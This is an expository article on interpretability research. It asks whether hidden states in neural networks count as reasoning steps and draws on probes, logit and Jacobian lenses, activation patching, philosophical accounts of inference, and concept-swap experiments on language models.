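# Hidden representations in deep neural networks as intermediate computational states, and whether they are reasoning steps

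## Hidden states and the tools that read and change them

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, or list of numbers, and outputs another. The vectors between the input and the output are the network's hidden states. They are hidden only in the sense that someone who sees just the input and output does not see them. Training adjusts the weights in the layers until the outputs are right. It does not specify what the hidden states should contain, so researchers have to measure them afterwards to find out.

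*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions work from 1991 in which Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a simple network as it took in a sentence word by word. Language models have since made the study of hidden states more pressing. When a user asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model can answer "eight" without ever writing "spider". Something in the network has to lead from webs to eight. In such cases, it is an open question whether the network computes a state that stands for "spider", and whether such a state would count as a step of reasoning.

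### Layers as functions applied in turn

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes a network of n layers as one function inside another, f(x) = f_n(…f_2(f_1(x))). Setting h_0 = x, the hidden state at layer l is

h_l = f_l(h_(l−1)),

and the last of these vectors is the output. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases), and then applies a simple non-linear function to each number. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The non-linear part is essential, because two purely linear layers in a row do nothing that a single linear layer could not do.

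If a layer outputs d numbers, each of its hidden states is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. In large models, d is in the thousands.

So a hidden state is literally an intermediate state of a computation, like a partial sum when someone adds up a column of figures. But this is true of every layer of every network, whatever its weights, so it doesn't show that hidden states are reasoning steps. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) tested a network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, when its weights were still random. The error rate of a simple classifier reading the network's states fell from 8% to 2% as it moved up through the layers. Those states were intermediate, and even useful, but nobody would say that the untrained network was reasoning about digits.

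The same overall function can also be divided into different sequences of steps. An engineer can merge two layers into one function, or add a layer that shuffles the numbers and another that puts them back in order. The outputs stay exactly the same, but the number of intermediate states changes. Calling one of those states a reasoning step is therefore a further claim about what the state contains and how the rest of the network uses it.

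### A network small enough to read in full

Consider the task of putting out 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Programmers know it as XOR. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single artificial neuron cannot do it. The neuron can only draw a straight line across the plane of possible inputs, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. One hidden layer with two units is enough, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show with a solution from an earlier textbook:

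h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

Here h1 and h2 are the two numbers in a single hidden state, not two layers. There are only four inputs to run.

| Input (x1, x2) | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | Hidden state (h1, h2) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |

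The first hidden unit can naturally be read as counting how many inputs are 1, and the second as indicating whether both are. The output equals the count, minus 2 if both inputs are 1, which makes it zero in that case. Neither the count nor the indicator appears in the input or the output, so the network computes intermediate quantities.

The table also shows that the hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, so later layers cannot tell which position held the 1. Losing this information makes the problem easy, because a straight line can separate the cases in the latent space, which was not possible in the original plane.

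Trained networks are rarely this easy to interpret. *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a comparable hand-built example for the rule "if x then y else z", in which one hidden unit is on when x and y are both true and the other when x is false and z is true. The chapter then trains a network of the same shape on the same rule. It learns the rule to within 1%, with weights such as 2.47, −2.74 and 0.0000236. One unit responds strongly only when x and y are true, much as in the hand-built version. The other is positive except when x is false and z is true, the reverse of its hand-built counterpart. Another training run can give quite different weights. A patient reader can still work out by hand what two hidden units do, but needs tools to interpret thousands.

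### Where the hidden states of a language model are

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. From then on there is one running vector at each token position. Researchers call it the residual stream, and a layer changes it only by adding to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write a layer in two moves:

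h′_l = h_(l−1) + Attn_l(h_(l−1))
h_l = h′_l + MLP_l(h′_l)

Attn is the attention part, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones and adds in a weighted mixture of information from them, which is how information about "webs" can reach the end of the sentence. MLP is the feed-forward part, a small network with one hidden layer that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix W_U maps the final vector to one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

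Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have written since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, because what one layer writes stays available to all later ones unless some layer removes it. A hidden state halfway through the model therefore contains both old and new information, much of it irrelevant to the next word. The complete intermediate state at that depth is the set of vectors at all positions, since attention can still retrieve information from earlier positions, but most experiments look at one position at a time.

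The model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running again on the result. It can write intermediate text this way before its answer, which is called chain of thought. Anyone can read this text, which is distinct from the hidden states the model computes while producing each token.

The simplest account of how a hidden state contains a concept is that a feature, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in latent space. If φ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present in h, and adding a multiple of φ to h strengthens it. The direction need not line up with any single number in the vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjusting the weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. To find candidate directions, researchers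 often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Not every concept fits this account. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat it as a useful approximation.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small model that tries to predict some property from hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs whose property is known, saves the hidden state h_l for each, and fits a classifier

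p = softmax(W·h_l + b)

to the known answers. Only W and b change; the network itself stays as it was. The researcher then measures accuracy on new inputs and repeats the exercise at other layers. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the layer-by-layer version, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

Alain and Bengio fitted probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what each picture showed. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first of sixteen blocks of layers and 31% after the last, with one tiny rise along the way. The error falls because later layers hold the information about the picture in a more usable form, not because they hold more of it. A layer can only work on what it receives, and by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information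 about X than Y does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of computer code for the same lion. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone who had to escape the lion.

The XOR network is a small example of the same effect. No linear probe on the inputs can detect when exactly one of them is on, although the inputs determine this. A linear probe on the hidden layer gets all four cases right.

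A successful probe shows that a property can be recovered from the hidden state by simple means, but not that the network uses it. In the XOR network, a probe that sees only h1 can detect perfectly when both inputs are on by checking whether h1 exceeds 1.5, but the network uses h2 to cancel the output in that case. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the property may be present in a form that no linear probe can detect. A more flexible probe might find it, but Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe may be computing the property rather than detecting it in the hidden state.

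### The logit lens

A probe needs a list of labelled examples and a property chosen in advance. The logit lens needs neither. It takes the matrix that the model applies to its final hidden state and applies it early:

logits_l = W_U·h_l

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary at layer l, as if that layer were the last. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct next token, C, might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and rank first by the final layer.

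The method depends on the residual stream. Every layer adds to the same vector, so a half-finished vector may already resemble the finished one. But a middle layer may not store information in a format that W_U can decode. In the XOR network, applying the output map directly to the inputs gives x1 − 2·x2, which is −2 for (0, 1) and −1 for (1, 1). The correct outputs are 1 and 0, so the lens gives the wrong answers even though the inputs contain all the information needed.

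The same thing happens in real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open language models. In its example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens shows nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens adds a trained correction at each layer. Uninterpretable output from the logit lens is therefore poor evidence that a layer has computed nothing.

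Even when the lens gives a sensible word, it shows only that the hidden state would make that word likely if the model had to produce its output at that point. It doesn't show what the layer is computing. A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens, instead ranks words by a hidden state's average effect on how likely the model is to produce them, now or later. Both lenses are limited to single tokens, so they are poorly suited to a concept like photoperiodism, whose name may take several. Both also only read the hidden state, and researchers have to change it to find out whether later layers depend on the word.

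### Activation patching

Activation patching is a controlled intervention that copies part of one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe it as three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its internal vectors. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. In the third run, the researcher repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one vector, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, with the corresponding vector from the clean run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that vector carried information that affects the answer.

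To put a number on the movement, let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

which is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch. The effect is then 3.5/7, or one half. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position of interest and gets a map of where the effect is large.

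Activation patching traces only the differences between two prompts, so the results depend on which pair is used. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in vectors from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while swapping in vectors from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language. Patching does not detect anything the two prompts have in common, however important it is to the answer.

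The direction of the swap matters. Putting clean vectors into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted vectors into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a simple example to show that the two tests can give different results. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but damaging either one breaks the result. If C needs only one of them, damaging A alone does nothing, but restoring either one works. Real models contain arrangements of the second kind, such as backup attention heads that take over when others fail. In one study, these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a head could look much less important than it was.

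Restoring an answer is also weak evidence of where the model computed it. A vector from layer 20 of the clean run comes after nineteen layers of clean processing, so it may only carry a result that layer 8 produced.

Technical choices in patching can change which layers appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda took 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, five at a time. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors, as earlier work had done, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another real subject, the peak almost disappeared. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and recommend swapping in real subjects instead.

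Even values taken from a real input can put the network in a state that no input produces, if the patch replaces only part of the hidden state. Suppose the XOR network receives input (1, 1) and is patched with values from (0, 1). Copying the whole hidden state gives (1, 0) and an output of 1, as expected. Copying only h2 gives the state (2, 0) and an output of 2, and copying only h1 gives (1, 1) and an output of −1. No input produces either of these last two states or their outputs. The patches prove that the output depends on each unit, but it remains unclear how well behaviour in these artificial states predicts normal behaviour.

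Patching can also test what a probe has found. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher changes only the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

h_new = h_dest + [(h_source − h_dest)·w] w

where h_source comes from the saved run and h_dest is the state it alters. If the output shifts as the property would predict, then the direction carries information that the model uses, at least on prompts like the ones in the test.

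## What would make a hidden state a reasoning step

Suppose a language model answers "eight" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and a probe can read "spider" from a hidden state halfway through the model. People draw three conclusions from findings like this. One is that the state is part of the computation that produced "eight". Another is that it is a reasoning step, in which the model worked out which animal the question meant before retrieving the number of legs. People may also conclude that the state explains the answer, so that a user who is told about it learns why the model said "eight".

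The claim about computation is true of every hidden state, so we don't need a probe to establish it. The claims about reasoning and explanation can each be true without the other. A model might reason through concepts that no human has, so its steps would explain nothing to the user. Or a user might accept an explanation that mentions a spider when the model had only memorised "eight" as the answer to questions about webs and legs.

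### What philosophers require of inference

A person wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what makes this an inference and not just three thoughts in a row. He answers that a thinker who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of that. He calls this the Taking Condition. It isn't enough for the earlier thoughts to cause the last one. Boghossian imagines a depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, though the depressive has not inferred the second thought from the first.

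It is hard to say what "taking" is. If it is a belief about premises and conclusions, it seems too sophisticated for a child who works out where a friend is hiding. The thinker would also seem to need a further inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and so on without end. Smithies's *Inference Without the Taking Condition* argues that we can understand inference without the condition. Boghossian's *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) keeps the condition and suggests that taking is more like an intuition, which can guide thought without further inference. Boghossian compares it to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left.

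In the same essay, Boghossian excludes machines because inference in his sense is something for which we can hold the thinker responsible, and we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. No measurement of a hidden state could change that. But he is describing the notion of inference that matters to the theory of knowledge, and he grants that a simpler notion may cover what people call inference in animals, the human visual system and machines.

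Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, treats reasoning as following a rule. In his view, someone follows a rule when they act on a disposition to respond in a certain way and the response seems right to them. Someone who picks 125 as a random number has nothing to check, but someone who gives 125 as the sum of 68 and 57 is disposed to withdraw the answer if a second calculation comes out differently. This openness to correction is essential to what Broome means by "seeming right", which he says is not a feeling. He thinks that having such a disposition already amounts to taking the premises to support the conclusion, at least implicitly.

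A language model could show this kind of openness in its behaviour, since a researcher can observe whether it corrects an answer after checking it. But that behaviour would belong to the whole model over a stretch of text. A transformer runs through its layers once to compute each token, and during that pass no layer can return its output to an earlier layer to be processed again. Broome's account therefore does little to help us decide whether a single hidden state is a reasoning step.

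Functional accounts are easier to apply. Hilary Kornblith, whom Boghossian quotes, counts as reasoning any transition in which representational states interact on the basis of their content. His example is the piping plover, which feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. A network could meet this standard, perhaps too easily. Boghossian objects that the depressive's habit also depends on the content of his thoughts, so it would count as reasoning too.

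Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, set a stricter standard. In what they call a bare inferential transition, a logical rule built into the thinker's mental architecture leads from one thought to the next. The rule must work the same way whatever the thoughts are about, but the thinker need not be conscious of it. In one experiment they cite, people saw "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q easier for them to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. An association would ideally work in both directions, whereas the logical rule works only from p to q.

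Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also point out that an association can lead to a true thought. Someone who eats a banana every morning may come to associate the thought of eating a banana with the thought of eating something yellow. Bananas are yellow, but the habit no longer depends on that fact. Evidence that bananas are really red would stop a person from inferring "yellow", whereas an association weakens only when one thought repeatedly occurs without the other. Similarly, a model trained on text where "webs" often appears near "eight legs" could get from one to the other by association and be right. A model that infers should be able to use other facts it has learned about whichever animal it has identified.

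A trained network could plausibly have such a rule in its weights. It is less clear that the network meets another of their requirements, that thoughts have parts in the way a sentence has words. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), which applies these accounts to language models, notes that the criteria for bare inferential transitions do not require good rules, so a model that follows a bad rule could still be inferring. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) takes the more deflationary view that reasoning in language models is not meaningfully separate from inference under uncertainty. If that makes every next-word prediction a case of reasoning, the term no longer helps to identify the reasoning steps within a single prediction.

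### When a state represents something

Functional accounts assume that the states have content. Machine learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation, but *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses the word in the stricter sense of cognitive science. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

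Harding measures information by

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about property Z before seeing the hidden state h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate directly, but a probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy) can't be lower. Suppose a set of questions describes one of four animals, each equally often, without naming it. The initial uncertainty is 2 bits. If a probe identifies the animal with an average loss of 0.5 bits, the states carry at least 1.5 bits of information about it.

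To test whether a model uses the information about a property, a researcher removes that information from the hidden state, leaves the rest of the state alone, and checks whether the model does worse. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain. Leaving the rest alone is also hard because the same numbers encode several properties. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", a model must choose between "waves" and "wave". Erasing which nouns are singular might also damage the information about which noun is the subject, and either loss could lead to the wrong verb.

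The possibility of error matters because representations should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In Harding's invented example, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a hidden state can represent "waltzes" as a verb when it is a noun.

Harding regards her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition, and others have revised them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion about error as redundant for beliefs and adds coherence and uniformity. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the criterion about error, and objects that tying representation to a single task, as Harding does, makes explanations less general. This objection is serious for reasoning, because a state that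 stands for "spider" only when the question is about legs is a poor candidate for the conclusion that the animal is a spider.

A premise is a proposition, so a state that represents only the concept "spider" is not yet a premise. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts from propositions, which can be true or false, and from attitudes to propositions, such as believing or supposing them. A model may represent "spider" just as strongly when asked how many legs a spider's usual insect prey has, where the answer is six. The reasoning requires the proposition that the animal in question is a spider. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that goes some way towards reading propositions. It uses one probe for names, one for countries and a third to match names to countries, and so recovers propositions such as "Greg lives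 in Italy".

Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a record of a system's propositional attitudes over time. An extended version would also link earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped form. Such a log would show directly whether a model reached "eight" through "spider", but researchers do not yet have broad and reliable methods for producing one. The project does not depend on whether models have minds, because Chalmers uses a loose notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat can represent the current temperature and have another temperature as its goal.

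### Levels of description and faithful explanations

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. Here, the network computes the number of legs of the animal in the question. The algorithmic level describes how it does so. The network might identify the animal and then look up how many legs it has, or it might go straight from "webs" and "legs" to "eight". The implementation level describes the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them.

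Researchers know the implementation almost completely, because they can inspect every weight and hidden state. The claim that a hidden state is a reasoning step belongs to the algorithmic level, and it could be false even if the descriptions at the other two levels are true. Harding mentions that models may have no representational explanation at the algorithmic level.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the levels to distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer closely match the model's own. For the hand-built XOR network, "output 1 if the inputs differ" is behaviourally faithful because it gives the right output for all four input pairs. But only "count the inputs that are on, then subtract 2 if both are" also predicts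 the network's hidden states.

A good explanation must do more than match the network's states, since an exact copy of the network would match them perfectly without helping anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to compress what they describe into a form that people can understand. How close the match must be depends on the purpose, because a safety guarantee requires more precision than rough steering of a model's behaviour. They acknowledge that a model may rely on concepts that humans cannot grasp. They conjecture, without arguing for it, that humans can understand most of what matters in a model's behaviour.

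An explanation that satisfies a researcher may be useless to the person affected by the output. Chalmers uses "interpretability" for explanations aimed at theorists and "explainability" for those aimed at ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. In *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) try to connect hidden states with explanations for ordinary people. They call a layer explainable, relative to some method of generating explanations, if inputs with similar hidden states always receive similar explanations. They prove that, under mild conditions, if one layer is explainable, so are all earlier layers and the raw input. Since even the pixels of a photograph can have this property, it is too weak to show that a hidden state explains anything. Wolf and colleagues leave out whether people can understand the explanation, which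 they say cannot be formalised.

### Five tests on the spider question

Together, these accounts suggest five tests for whether a hidden state is a reasoning step in the functional sense: information, use, order, reuse and a stable description. Passing them would not show that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion, in Boghossian's sense, or that a user would find the step illuminating.

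To pass the test of information, the hidden state must carry the intermediate result. Here that means a probe can identify the animal as a spider from the state, although the word "spider" is not in the prompt. The probe should also work for other animals and for descriptions that were not in its training data, and it should not output "spider" when the question is about the spider's prey.

To test whether a model uses a state, researchers can change the state and check whether the output changes to match its new content. If they replace the "spider" state with the corresponding state from a question about the animal that makes honey, the answer should change from "eight" to "six", because bees have six legs. Such a change is stronger evidence of use than a drop in accuracy after erasing the state, since many kinds of damage can lower accuracy. It also meets Harding's criterion about error,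 because the model is now treating the animal that spins webs as a bee.

A state that passes both of these tests must also occur at the right point in the computation. The "spider" state should arise after the model has processed "spins webs" and before it has computed the answer. Changing "spins webs" to "makes honey" in the prompt should turn the state into "bee". If "eight" is already present in a usable form at layer 10 and "spider" appears only at layer 15, the "spider" state cannot have been a step towards that answer. Timing can be hard to establish because a probe's failure to detect a state at an early layer doesn't prove that the state is absent there.

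A state passes the reuse test if other operations can also use it. For example, if a researcher copies the "spider" state into a run that asks which class of animals the honey-maker belongs to, the answer should change from "insects" to "arachnids". This test corresponds to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirement that rules not depend on the subject matter. It may be too strict, since a person can draw a conclusion and use it only once, and the count in the XOR network is an intermediate result even though only one sum uses it. But if the state works only for questions about legs, it is hard to tell an inference from a special routine for questions about webs and legs.

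Finally, the description of the state has to be compared with others that fit the same results. "Eight-legged animal" fits the swap with the bee just as well as "spider" does. To tell them apart, a researcher could put in the state for a scorpion, which also has eight legs, and ask whether the animal has a sting in its tail. If the state identifies the animal, the answer should change to "yes", but if it holds only the number of legs, the answer should stay the same. Another possibility is that the model has no separate step for the animal and several weak associations add up to "eight". If two descriptions are equally simple and predict the results equally well, the experiments give no reason to prefer the one in which the model represents a spider.

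## The view that hidden states hold intermediate conclusions

On this view, a model that answers "eight" to the question about webs may have worked out "spider" first. Some of its hidden states hold conclusions, and later layers use them much as a person uses a premise. The claim covers only a small part of what hidden states contain, and its defenders accept that models produce many words without any such step.

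Some of the early evidence came from attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph included features for Texas, which the prompt does not name, and these strengthened features that favoured "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

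The same researchers found that the model planned its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit".

Attribution graphs take a lot of work because their features come from large dictionaries that require a lot of compute to train, and each graph describes only one prompt. Much of the case for intermediate conclusions now rests on a less laborious method, the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The experiments mostly use three of Anthropic's own models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

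### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer l and token position t. Later layers process the altered state, so the final hidden state changes too, both at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. If δ is small enough, the change is close to

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) · δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each number in the final vector changes with each number in the earlier one. Multiplying the result by W_U gives the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary.

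A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to talk about a concept with whatever it is doing with the concept at the time. Strengthening "spider" might favour "eight" in a question about legs and "Australia" in a conversation about dangerous holidays. In both contexts, the model also becomes a little more likely to say "spider" sooner or later. Averaging over many contexts keeps this shared effect and mostly washes out the others. Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and average over all of them and over all pairs of positions in which t′ is no earlier than t:

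J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

There is one such matrix for each layer. The lens applies it to a hidden state and then finishes as the model would:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before W_U. The logit lens is the special case where J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The averaged Jacobian instead estimates how to translate layer l's format into the final layer's.

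The Jacobian lens also includes words that the model might say several tokens later, which seems to matter a good deal. Anthropic invited three responses to the work and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out that versions of the lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

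The three lenses give different results on a question that the model answers with "red" by way of "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's depth, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows fragments such as "vah" below layer 58 and "Mars" only from that layer on. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, because it is trained to predict the model's final output and so learns to predict the answer from early clues. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the output, but the best at finding intermediate results on all six sets of prompts where the researchers knew in advance what to look for.

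Each row of the matrix W_U·J_l, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in latent space that belongs to one token, such as v_spider for "spider". There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so together they can build any hidden state. The J-space therefore includes only the points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can build with non-negative weights. Any hidden state can then be split into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. In Sonnet 4.5, it has readable content from about layer 38 to layer 92. Before those layers the lens mostly gives noise, and after them it just shows the next word.

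### Swapping a spider for an ant

The J-lens vectors also give researchers a way to change a hidden state. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are v_spider and v_ant. Its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives two coordinates, c = V⁺h, which measure how much of each vector h contains. The swap exchanges them and leaves alone everything in h that lies outside the plane of the two vectors:

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

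If c is (5, 1), then c_swapped is (1, 5), and the swap subtracts 4·v_spider and adds 4·v_ant. This method needs only the names of the two concepts, whereas activation patching needs a second prompt to supply the new values.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers of Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". The hidden state carries information that the prompt does not state, and the answer depends on it.

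The method also worked on prompts that don't require looking up facts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model represented "fight" in advance as a rhyme and ended the couplet with "the coming fight". Replacing that representation with "light" made it write "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese for "big", but the lens also showed the English word "big". Swapping the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "long". Another prompt gave the model a history of choices ending in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked for its next choice as a single letter. The lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and exchanging them reversed the choice in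 both versions.

The researchers then ran the swap on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the true intermediate with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as a success only if the model's first choice became the answer that fitted the replacement. This happened in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These rates are high because random damage to a hidden state would rarely produce one particular wrong answer. Swaps along the directions of the logit lens, which earlier studies had used in a similar way, succeeded less often on all three models.

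### Could the swap be smuggling in the answer?

The vector for "spider" might partly encode "8", and the vector for "ant" might partly encode "6". Swapping one vector for the other would then change the answer directly, without a second step that maps an animal to its number of legs.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers and comparing the effects. If swapping the concepts worked only because it also partly swapped the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

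Nanda considers a subtler version of the objection. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and get "Paris" without first identifying the country. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well in the middle layers. In the published results, swapping the intermediate was clearly more effective there, and Nanda thinks this shortcut is unlikely. But he reports that the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts in his own replication, which used the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The timing control therefore supports a two-step process as the general pattern, though particular questions may be exceptions.

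Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the hidden state. For each of 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for the unstated concept without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that hinted at the concept in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split this direction into a J-space part, which held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder.

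| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the new direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

Clamping holds the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the unaltered run, so that later layers cannot write the new concept into the J-space. The drop from 28% to 6% indicates that even the remainder had worked mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. However, clamping also keeps the original concept in place, so that one part of the hidden state represents China while the other represents France. The 6% result shows that the J-space usually prevails when the two parts conflict, but not that the remainder plays no part when they agree.

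### Three results in one sum

A calculation with several stages lets researchers test the order of the steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The intermediate results are 21 and then 42. The lens put 21 at the top of its ranking at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

To check that the model used the numbers at those depths, the researchers altered them one layer at a time. They took the average hidden state over many sums in which the first result had some other value, subtracted the average over sums in which it was 21, and added the difference to the hidden state. This changed the final answer around layer 71 but had no effect earlier or later. Altering 42 in the same way worked around layer 79, and altering 49 worked only near the end. Each change worked at the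 depths where the lens shows that number.

Swaps on the same sum in Sonnet 4.5 are perhaps the best evidence that the swapped vectors don't already contain the final answer. When the researchers swapped 42 for 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A ready-made answer in the vector for 63 would have pushed the model towards the same answer both times, but the result depended on which operations remained. The lens also showed the word "doubled", as if the model had merged "times" and "2" into one operation, and swapping it for "tripled" again gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

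The first addition looks different, because swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had almost no effect. The model seems to compute 21 outside the J-space and put only the result there, so reading the J-space would show that the model had reached 21 but not how.

### One state, several questions

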